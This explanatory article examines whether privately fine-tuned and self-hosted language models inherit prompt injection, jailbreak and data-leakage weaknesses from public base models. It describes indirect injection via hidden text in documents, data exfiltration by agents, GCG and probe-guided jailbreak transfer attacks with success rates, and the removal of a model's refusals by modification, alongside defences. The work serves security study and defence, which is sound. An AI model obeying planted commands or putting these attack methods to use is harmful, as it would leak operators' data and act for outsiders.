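# How private AI models inherit prompt injection and data leakage weaknesses from public ones

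## Private models, prompt injection and data leakage

A private model is a language model that an organisation has fine-tuned on its own data, runs on machines it controls, or both. A language model is a program that continues text using its weights (or parameters), which are billions of numbers set during training. Few organisations can afford to train a model from scratch, so most start from a base model that another developer has released. If the base model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights. A business can then adapt the model and run it on its own servers. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the business can keep using its copy even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions.

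Prompt injection and data leakage are two security problems for organisations that use language models. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Data leakage occurs when text that a model has learned from, or can read, reaches someone who should not have it. Organisations often adopt private models hoping to avoid both problems. Whether they do depends on whether each weakness comes from the weights they downloaded, the way all such models work, or the software that runs them.

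### From a public download to a company assistant

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant for its claims staff. It first chooses an open-weight model, probably a small one. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that those with seven to nine billion parameters drew 33.8% of all downloads. The developer has usually trained such a model twice, first on a huge amount of text, which produces the base model, and then on example conversations, which teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The insurer uses the version that has been through both rounds of training and can already chat.

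The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The insurer collects several thousand past claims with good replies and trains the model until similar replies become more probable. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, costs less because it freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The weights that the public developer released stay unchanged, which is a reason to expect public weaknesses to persist but doesn't prove that they will, since a small addition can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

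Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes. Quantization stores them at lower precision, and at 4 bits each they take up about 4 gigabytes and fit on cheaper hardware. The insurer can quantize the model itself or download a copy that someone else has quantized. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main site for sharing open models, reported that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups concentrate on quantizing, adapting and redistributing base models. Someone the insurer doesn't know may therefore have altered the model after the original developer released it.

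The weights need a serving program to load them and handle requests. The insurer builds an application around that program to assemble the model's input each time. The input consists of a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, documents retrieved from internal files, and the conversation so far. The application may also offer tools, such as searching the claims database or emailing a customer. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out.

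### Three meanings of "private"

Companies use the word "private" for three arrangements that protect rather different things.

A company can fine-tune a model and leave it on a provider's servers. Some providers offer their own closed models for this, and the customer never sees the weights. Others use open models. Hugging Face noted that the startup Thinking Machines built the model options for its fine-tuning service, Tinker, entirely on open weights. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on a US-based provider's infrastructure. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. In this arrangement, the customer shapes the model's behaviour, but the provider's machines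 hold the weights and process every prompt.

Alternatively, a company can run an unmodified open-weight model on its own machines. No company data enters the weights, and prompts and documents stay in-house as long as no other part of the system sends them out. But attackers can download the same model and practise on it.

The insurer both fine-tunes the model and hosts it. Attackers don't have the fine-tuned weights, although they may well have those of the original model. But the fine-tuned model may have memorised parts of the claims files, and the insurer now has servers to protect. Hosting a model locally mainly controls where data goes in normal use, and doesn't limit what a malicious document can make the model do.

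### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker personally enters the instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, discussed an example by Riley Goodside, who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate the text that followed into French. The text was an English sentence telling the model to ignore the translation request and print a mocking phrase, and the model printed the phrase.

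In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are placed in material that the model reads, such as an email, web page or file. For example, a repair shop could send an insurer an estimate with a line of white text telling any AI assistant to end its summary with a remark about the weather. If a claims handler then requests a summary and it ends that way, the shop has influenced the output of a system on which it has no account.

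A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For instance, a user might get a model trained not to swear to do so by asking it to write lines for a foul-mouthed pirate in a play. A jailbreak doesn't have to involve an operator's instructions or a third party's document.

Willison, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by how the input came about. Prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Usage remains unsettled. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* notes that OWASP, a software security foundation, groups the two together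 in its 2025 list of language-model risks. The distinction matters because resistance to jailbreaks comes largely from training, so further training can erode it, while prompt injection also depends on what an application feeds to the model and lets it do. An experiment on jailbreaks is therefore only partial evidence about prompt injection, which should concern the insurer more because its own staff have little reason to jailbreak their assistant.

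The security company Preamble seems to have been the first to report the weakness. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble's staff wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and received confirmation within 30 minutes, but kept the matter confidential until 22 September. By then Goodside had published his examples, and Willison had proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives the same order of events.

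Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text a visitor types into a website runs as a command to its database. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with their current architecture, in which instructions and data arrive as one stream of text.

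Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues brought indirect prompt injection to prominence in 2023 with *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own applications built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Hidden text on a web page could steer the Bing assistant open beside it. They also observed that even offline models are exposed if they retrieve personal files or documentation, because an attacker can poison those files. This last point matters most for private models, because a company can run a model on its own servers and still feed it invoices, emails and CVs from strangers.

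### What can leak

A private model puts four bodies of data at risk. The first is the base model's training data, which is mostly public web text but can include personal details or code that nobody meant to circulate. Models memorise some passages, and recovering them by querying the model is called extraction. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) place extraction in the same family as membership inference, which establishes only whether a given record was in the training data. Even that can be harmful if a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, because it may reveal that someone was a patient there.

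Fine-tuning data can leak by the same mechanism. These records are the company's own and are usually more sensitive than a web page.

A model can repeat anything in its input, including the system prompt, retrieved documents and the conversation, even though this text does not enter its weights. Willison recounted that a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot in September 2022 to reply to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to disclose its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude. That leak was only embarrassing, but an assistant with customer files and tools may be open to exfiltration, the sending of data that an application can read to someone who should not have it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.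 The insurer's assistant has all three as soon as it can look up claims, open estimates from repair shops and send email.

Lastly, the serving software also stores data, such as logs of old conversations, temporary copies of other users' requests, and passwords for the databases the tools use. An attacker can reach this data through an ordinary software flaw or an unprotected server, without prompting the model.

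The arrangement that a company chooses decides which of these data exist and who has to guard them:

| Data at risk | Fine-tuned model on a provider's servers | Unmodified model on own machines | Fine-tuned model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | In the weights | In the weights | In the weights |
| Fine-tuning data | In the weights and the provider's files | None | In the weights and the company's files |
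| Text in the model's input | Passes through the provider | Stays in-house unless a reply or tool sends it out | Stays in-house unless a reply or tool sends it out |
| Data held by the serving software | Mainly the provider's task to guard | The company's task to guard | The company's task to guard |

### Many firms, few bases

A private model can share weights, design and surrounding software with public systems. Shared weights are the closest tie, because any descendant (a model made from a base model by further training, compression or merging) starts from the public weights. Shared design is more widespread, since nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture and go through similar instruction training. Two models with no weights in common may therefore fail in the same way. Companies also tend to use off-the-shelf serving programs, retrieval tools and connectors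 with whichever model they choose. A flaw in one of these components affects both private and public deployments, and replacing the model does not remove it.

Shared weights matter more in practice when more organisations build on the same base models. The available figures suggest that model use is heavily concentrated. Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, but the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of downloads. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of Meta, maker of the Llama models, peaked at 44% and then fell to 11%.

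Counts of Qwen's descendants vary with the method used. Hugging Face put them at more than 113,000 in March 2026, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Its August figure, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448, with some 180 to 210 new models appearing each day. Alibaba claimed over 300,000, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). These counts cover only published models, so they would not include the insurer's assistant. Lambert and Brand also caution that a large internal deployment can register as a single download, while automated systems inflate download totals, particularly for small models. The figures are good evidence of which base models developers prefer, but only indirect evidence of what companies run.

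In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, including documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery platform DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported for the news site The Record that the two Republican chairmen found both startups and Fortune 500 companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each, and it estimated that replacing one of its models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Anysphere had built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The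 public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model, so until then customers could not have known which model's known weaknesses to check for in Cursor. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", which would let buyers trace the models inside a product.

The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on China, and the three companies, which the committees described as illustrative, cannot establish how common the practice is. The chairmen's foreword goes further, claiming that renamed products each carry "the original model's training and behavior without disclosing its origin". The Cursor case supports the claim about disclosure, but their own evidence about behaviour is mixed. Bot Mutiny reports from the same investigation that modifying an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an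 estimated cost of $4,400. Modification can evidently remove some behaviour, so experiments are needed to determine which weaknesses remain.

### Access and success rates

Such experiments differ first in how much access they give the attacker. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's weights and can calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the model's output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. With no-box access, the attacker can't query the target at all, and instead prepares text elsewhere, plants it in a document and hopes the target reads it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. The NIST scheme that SC Media summarised includes a gray-box category between white-box and black-box.

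Private models often fall into that middle ground. If a company runs an open-weight model unmodified, everyone has white-box access to that model, even if they can't reach the company's server. An attacker who has guessed the base of the insurer's fine-tuned model has white-box access to the base, but perhaps no access to the fine-tuned model itself. The obvious strategy is to develop the attack on the base and rely on transfer, which is when an attack developed on one model also works on another.

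Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. If 30 of 200 planted documents cause an assistant to send a test message, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on what testers count as success and on whether they allow one attempt or several per task. Retries matter because a model's output varies between runs, and according to AE Studio's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022) this lets attackers try variations until one works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A rate of 5% becomes 64% after 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and repeating a failed wording will probably gain less than the formula implies, but an attacker who learns from failures may gain more.

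Showing that a fine-tuned model inherited a weakness from its base model requires testing the same attack on unrelated models. Suppose an attack developed on a base model succeeds 60% of the time there, 40% of the time on a fine-tuned descendant, and 35% of the time on an unrelated model. Because the unrelated model is almost as vulnerable as the descendant, most of the descendant's vulnerability probably has a cause other than inherited weights, such as a design that all three models share.

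## Why theory predicts that the weaknesses carry over

Three claims suggest that a private model will share its base model's weaknesses. The first is that language models have no built-in way to tell instructions from data. The second is that ordinary fine-tuning does little to teach them one. The third is that fine-tuning starts from the public weights and usually leaves much of the behavior they produce in place. If the first claim is right, a private model will be open to prompt injection in general. The claims about fine-tuning support the narrower prediction that specific attacks which work on the base model will often work on models fine-tuned from it.

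### One stream of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The insurer's system prompt, the claims handler's request and the repair shop's estimate all go through the same lookup table, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in each. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model therefore receives the meaning and order of the tokens, but no record of their authority.

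The model's layers then combine information from different tokens through a calculation called attention. At each position, the model gives every available token *j* a weight α<sub>j</sub> and adds up the tokens' contributions *v*<sub>j</sub>:

output = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>

The attention weights sum to one and depend on the tokens' content and position. The formula has no term for a token's source. The system prompt and the estimate both contribute to the same sum, which the model uses to predict the next token.

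In the talk *Practical LLM Security*, Nvidia security architect Harang (2024) gave a harmless variant of Goodside's translation trick, in which the passage to be translated asks for the square root of 144. A model might translate the passage, answer 12, or do both. All three are plausible continuations, and the architecture has no rule that makes any of them an error.

Databases do have such a rule. A parameterised query, the usual fix for SQL injection, sets the command before adding the visitor's text, so the text can only fill a blank in it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against taking the comparison too far. He argues that it leads security staff to expect an equivalent fix, when inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to call the model an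 "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using on the outsider's behalf. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He bases this on the models' design rather than on measurements, but it follows fairly directly from how they work.

Developers try to mark the boundaries between sources with role tags, special tokens that label text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train chat models to rank these sources. But the tags are more tokens in the same stream, and the model has to learn what they imply. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well four open-weight models had learned this. They put identical web text between different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise each tag's effect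 on the model's internal state. They then placed real user messages from 200 conversations between tool tags. The classifiers still gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's, and never more than 20% of being a tool's.

The confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a file, the success rate was 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly. Since only the text around the command varied, the confusion is probably one reason the attacks succeeded. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

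Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer an impossibility proof. Suppose an ideal detector has to tell from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the ideal detector is wrong 5% of the time. Some overlap is certain at the level of embeddings, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues add that training covers a finite number of ways to write a message, whereas an attacker has an unlimited supply. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee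 perfect protection.

The theorem is weaker than it first appears. After the first layer, a token's representation also reflects its context, including any role tags, so a model could in principle learn to keep the two kinds of text apart. Pant and colleagues assume that it does not. The property they prove unattainable is also only consistency, which requires that a decision, such as whether to send an email, not change when the same untrusted content arrives in a different encoding. A model that obeyed every planted command, regardless of encoding, would meet this requirement. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust guarantees, but it does not show how often attacks succeed.

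The computer's location makes no difference to these weaknesses, because a server in the insurer's basement loads the same weights and performs the same calculation as one in a provider's data centre.

### What fine-tuning rewards

Fine-tuning does change the model, so it could in principle remove the weakness. Whether it tends to do so depends on what the training rewards. Suppose the insurer has *N* past claims, each with documents *x*<sub>i</sub> and a good reply *y*<sub>i</sub>. In the standard procedure, which Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, set out for this situation, training starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, written together as θ, to reduce the loss

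*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>i,k</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i,1:k−1</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to token *k* of the good reply, given the documents and the reply so far. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to its reply's sum, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11. Reducing the loss therefore means making the good replies more probable.

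Now suppose an estimate *x*\* contains a planted command. If the insurer's past claims include nothing like it, the loss has no term for *x*\*. Two models that give identical probabilities to every reply in the training set have equal losses, even if one ignores planted commands and the other always obeys them. Minimizing the loss therefore does not favor the safer model. If the base model obeys such commands, nothing in the loss directly trains the descendant to stop.

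There may still be indirect pressure, because the same weights process ordinary claims and attacks. Let ℓ\* be the loss for a safe reply to *x*\*. After a small training step of size η, it changes by approximately

Δℓ\* ≈ −η ∇ℓ\* · ∇*L*

where ∇ stands for the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest. If the two directions broadly agree, training on claims also makes the safe reply more probable. If they conflict, it makes the safe reply less probable. Only if they are perpendicular does nothing happen, to this approximation.

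The formula can't tell us which case to expect, and the insurer's records could lead to either one. Customers' letters contain many legitimate requests, such as asking the insurer to send a copy of the policy to a new address. If the good replies usually did what the letters asked, training would reward the model for acting on requests found in documents, which is roughly what an attacker wants it to do. So whether ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's resistance to prompt injection, and in which direction, is largely a matter of chance.

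### Starting from the public weights

LoRA shows most clearly how much of a base model can survive fine-tuning. In the insurer's rank-16 example, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as the 16,777,216 it leaves frozen. The example is realistic in size because Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has internal representations of width 4,096, according to *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025).

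The update is restricted in form as well as size. For an internal state *h*, the adapted matrix computes W*h* + BA*h*. Matrix A first reduces the 4,096 numbers in *h* to 16, and B is applied only to those 16. Whenever A*h* is zero, the adapted matrix gives exactly the same output as the public one, and the states for which this is true form a subspace of at least 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. Tan and colleagues treat the base model as a stand-in for models fine-tuned from it, partly because fine-tuning typically preserves much of the internal representation.

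But we can't infer anything about behaviour from the count alone. The product BA is the same size as W, so adding it can change all 16,777,216 entries of W. Training also tends to find 16 directions that matter for the loss, and the rank doesn't limit how large the change along them can be. Changes in each layer's output then carry into the next layer.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) report two cases in which a small update had a large effect. The first is SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore injected commands. Its LoRA update for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-70B has 349 million numbers, equal to about 0.5% of the model's weights. With the update, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at 92.2% when it saw only the question, but fell from 93.7% to 2.0% when a single worked example came first. The training data contained no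 prompts of that form. The second case is their own defence, which trains 46,080 numbers, fewer than one for every million weights in the same model. It cut the success rate of the strongest black-box attack they tried from 99% to 1%.

Unlike the insurer's fine-tuning, both updates were designed to change how the model treats injected text, and the smaller one also gives the model extra information about where each token came from. Although these cases don't show that training on insurance claims would have a comparable effect, they do show that changing less than 1% of the weights is a poor reason to expect the weaknesses to persist. The argument from the loss is better because it concerns what the training optimizes.

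### What would break the argument

A company could avoid instruction-following altogether by training a raw base model for one task, as a method called Jatmo does. Ye and colleagues note that a base model might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", since lists of questions are common in ordinary text. A base model that has only learned to summarize estimates may lack the general tendency to follow instructions that attackers exploit.

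Even so, a raw base model can pick up some of that habit from web text. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that the raw version of Mistral 7B scored higher on one test of following instructions than any of their three fine-tuned versions, although they consider the measure brittle. The insurer would also lose an assistant that could handle unforeseen requests.

Alternatively, the company can put the missing cases into the training data. Kariyappa and Suh took a public set of instructions and answers, some of which included a separate passage of data. They added an unrelated command to the passage in half of those examples and kept the original answer as the correct one. The loss now has terms for planted commands, so training directly rewards ignoring them. *SecPO* (2026) describes the same principle for AI agents. The application puts untrusted data in its own labelled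 section, and training on simulated injections teaches the model to take instructions only from the trusted prompt. This answers the argument from the loss, but leaves open how well the training works against attacks that nobody simulated.

### Architectures that mark trusted text

Several research groups have tried to change the design. Their methods all rely on the application to label each token by source, which it can usually do because it assembled the input. Wu and colleagues add a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its source. In their tests, this raised a model's average rate of resisting indirect injections by up to 15.75 percentage points.

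ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues' method, instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). This adds no weights, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instructions without attacks, so the improvement came from the design. When they removed the rotation from the planted commands, the model carried out almost twice as many of them. Under the same training, the vectors that Wu and colleagues add gave no consistent improvement.

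A label added only at the input may fade as the text passes through the layers, so Kariyappa and Suh's method, AIR, adds a source vector at every layer. Other designs change attention directly. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) add a bias to the attention score for each combination of sources, which can sharply reduce the weight of untrusted text. Heads of Security does something similar but learns a separate setting for each attention head, one of the attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. Some heads can then still give weight to the estimate while others give it very little.

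| Design | Test | Attack success in comparison model | Attack success with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source vector at the input | White-box attack on Llama-3.1-8B, by Kariyappa and Suh | 77% with boundary markers only | 19.9% |
| AIR | The same attack and model | 77% with boundary markers only | 11.3% |
| ASIDE | Commands planted in text, average of six models | 14.7% with boundary markers only | 4.9% |
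| Attention bias by source | White-box attack on Llama-3-8B, by Zhang and colleagues | 3.2% with similar training but no source labels | 1.4% |
| Heads of Security | Strongest black-box attack on GPT-OSS-20B | 97% with no added defence | 10% |

The tests differ too much to rank the designs, but each design beat its comparison model. The 97% is notable even without the comparison, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by source.

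The results of Zhang and colleagues need the most caution. They acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content labeled untrusted as thoroughly as it suppresses an attack. In their training examples, only the planted command was labeled untrusted, while the document around it counted as permitted. The insurer can label a whole estimate as untrusted, but it can't single out the malicious line, which it could otherwise simply delete.

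Other designs can also make models less useful. Shilov and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on ASIDE, found that GPT-OSS-20B largely lost the ability to call tools when they applied ASIDE to it. Their own method preserved more of the models' usefulness, but not all of it. Llama-3.3-70B completed 58.5% of tasks with the method and 53.7% without it on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, but its score on a second test, AgentDyn, fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. A white-box attack on GPT-OSS-20B with the method still reached a 50% success rate, though it needed about three times as much computing power as against the undefended model.

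These methods make attacks harder without ruling them out. In Heads of Security, for instance, the weight on untrusted tokens can become very small but never reaches zero. Pant and colleagues' theorem exempts only designs that enforce strict separation, such as those with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on attention, or a policy engine outside the model. Most companies could adopt the last of these. The insurer's software could block emails to any address not on the claim file, whatever the model writes. David C likewise recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement. An attacker could still fool the model as easily as before but would gain less by doing so.

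A company that hosts a model privately and holds its weights can add source labels to the architecture, whereas a customer of a closed model has to wait for the provider to do it. But the company then has to retrain the model and run serving software that passes the labels along with the text. Downloading a standard model and fine-tuning it on past claims does not add source labels.

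## Experiments that try public-model attacks on private descendants

If fine-tuning leaves much of a base model's behaviour in place, attacks developed on the base should often work on private models the attacker has never seen. In December 2025 Tan and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks. Their attacker has the base model's weights and knows the target was fine-tuned from that base, but can't prompt the target and knows nothing about how its owner fine-tuned it.

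### Forty stand-ins for private models

Tan and colleagues started with eight public chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The 40 resulting models stood in for private ones. The fine-tuning was fairly light, a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Without any attack, both the original and the fine-tuned models complied with almost no harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself, so this check was needed before crediting later successes to the attack.

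The standard attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying, keeps the best swap, and repeats this hundreds of times. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish. GCG needs the model's weights, so Tan and colleagues ran it on each base model for 100 harmful requests and then tried the finished prompts on the descendants.

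They measured the transfer success rate, which is the share of prompts that work on both models:

TSR = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub>

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if prompt *i* works on the source model and 0 otherwise, and *t*<sub>i</sub> is the same for the target. If 45 of 100 prompts work on a base and 24 of those also work on a descendant, the rate is 24%. A classifier model labeled the successes. Two people checked 50 of them and judged 37 replies specific enough to be harmful, 13 vague and none meaningless.

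The table gives the average for each base's five descendants. Its last column is for the researchers' own attack, explained below.

| Base model | GCG run on the base | GCG run on the private weights | Probe-guided attack run on the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
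| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

GCG attacks succeeded roughly two to three times as often when the attacker had the private weights. But the descendants were no harder to attack directly than their bases. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG on the bases and tested the prompts there, it succeeded on 24% to 72% of requests, almost the same range as for the private weights. Fine-tuning seems to have stopped particular prompts from working without making the models more resistant. Dividing the transfer rates by the success rates on the bases suggests that between 36% and 56% of the prompts that worked on a base also worked on its descendants.

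### Predicting which prompts carry over

Tan and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could tell in advance which prompts would survive. When a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks which side of zero the total falls on:

*w* · *h* + *b* > 0

If *h* had only two numbers, every prompt would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and the probe would be a straight line separating prompts that transfer from those that don't.

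To train a linear probe, the attacker needs prompts with known outcomes. Since the attacker can't test prompts on the target, they fine-tune copies of the public base model on other data and test the prompts on those. Tan and colleagues trained probes on the base model's internal states using this method, then tested their predictions on a descendant left out of the training. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off at around 75% or higher from about the fifteenth layer. Accuracy held up even when the omitted descendant was the only one trained on mathematics. Whether a prompt still works after fine-tuning therefore seems to depend partly on properties that can be measured in the base model beforehand.

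The 75% may overstate this, however. A prompt was labelled transferable only if it worked on both models. Any prompts in the set that had failed on the base model would therefore be labelled non-transferable, so a probe could score well partly by recognising those failures.

The attack, Probe-Guided Projection, searches for wording that moves the base model's internal state both in the direction of *w* and in a direction that marks success on the base. It makes small edits to a pool of candidate texts, keeps the best and repeats. Between 67% and 89% of the prompts that worked on a base also worked on its descendants, a much higher share than for GCG. The attack doesn't need many fine-tuned copies. On one Llama 2 descendant, it succeeded 59% of the time with a single copy and 67% with three.

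It is less clear why the attack works so well. A probe can predict transfer well without helping to cause it. When Tan and colleagues replaced the linear probe with two non-linear ones, accuracy at predicting transfer rose from 77.4% to 82.7% and 80.5%, but the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 3% and 2%. They suspect that the non-linear probes distort the geometry of the internal states.

### The value of the private weights to an attacker

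On four of the eight base models, the probe-guided attack did better without the private weights than two established attacks did with them. On the other four, AutoDAN, an established attack that also edits a pool of texts, beat the probe-guided attack by using the private weights. These results don't show that keeping weights secret is pointless, because the attacks also differ in how they search and what they target, and a stronger method can win despite having less access.

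Comparing the same attack at two levels of access is fairer. GCG did much better with the private weights. The probe-guided attack succeeded on 66% to 78% of requests against Llama 2 7B's descendants when it could not query them, and on 75% to 85% when it could. Secrecy therefore limits attackers, but much less when they use a method designed for transfer.

### Shared ancestry is only part of the cause

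Tan and colleagues found that GCG prompts optimised on a descendant's own base model consistently transferred better than those optimised on other bases. Prompts optimised jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, itself a descendant of Llama 2, worked on 40.2% of requests for Llama 2 7B's descendants, but on only 0.6% to 21.8% for descendants of the other seven bases. The 0.6% was for descendants of Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same release, so belonging to the same model family was not enough for the prompts to transfer well.

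This pattern is less clear for the stronger attack. Many of the probe-guided prompts had success rates above 60% on descendants of an unrelated base. Even prompts from Llama 2 13B, the weakest source, averaged about 37% on unrelated targets, and prompts from Qwen 7B did better on a DeepSeek descendant than on Qwen's own. A descendant's own base was still usually the best source. But much of the attack's success must come from features that separately trained chat models share, so an attacker who guesses the wrong base may still succeed. Red-teaming competitions provide more evidence on unrelated models, including for indirect prompt injection.

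### Adapters, preference training and quantized copies

Tan and colleagues repeated the probe-guided attack on descendants made or stored in other ways, using one of the general instruction datasets throughout:

| How the descendant was made or stored | Transfer success, range across eight bases |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit weights | 62–83% |
| LoRA | 66–85% |
| Full fine-tuning, then preference training | 54–76% |
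| Full fine-tuning, quantized to 8 bits | 62–86% |
| Full fine-tuning, quantized to 4 bits | 57–82% |

LoRA and quantization made little difference, and with 100 requests per model, a gap of a few points could easily be chance. Preference training, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores from a second model trained on human judgements, lowered the attack success rate for every base by 5 to 13 points. This effect is probably real but small. Adding 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data also helped only modestly, and success rates still averaged 51.6% to 75.4%.

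All eight base models date from 2023 or 2024. The researchers also tested the attacks on models as small as 1.1 billion parameters and on two Llama models with 70 billion. The attacks succeeded 58% to 85% of the time on the small models and 52% to 64% of the time on the large ones. The researchers adapted the largest models only with LoRA, so they could not say whether full fine-tuning would protect a model of that size.

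A bigger limitation for the insurer is that every test was a jailbreak, so the results are only partial evidence about prompt injection. They make it more likely that injection prompts developed on a base model would also work on its descendants, but they don't measure how often.

### Rewriting the weights as a defence

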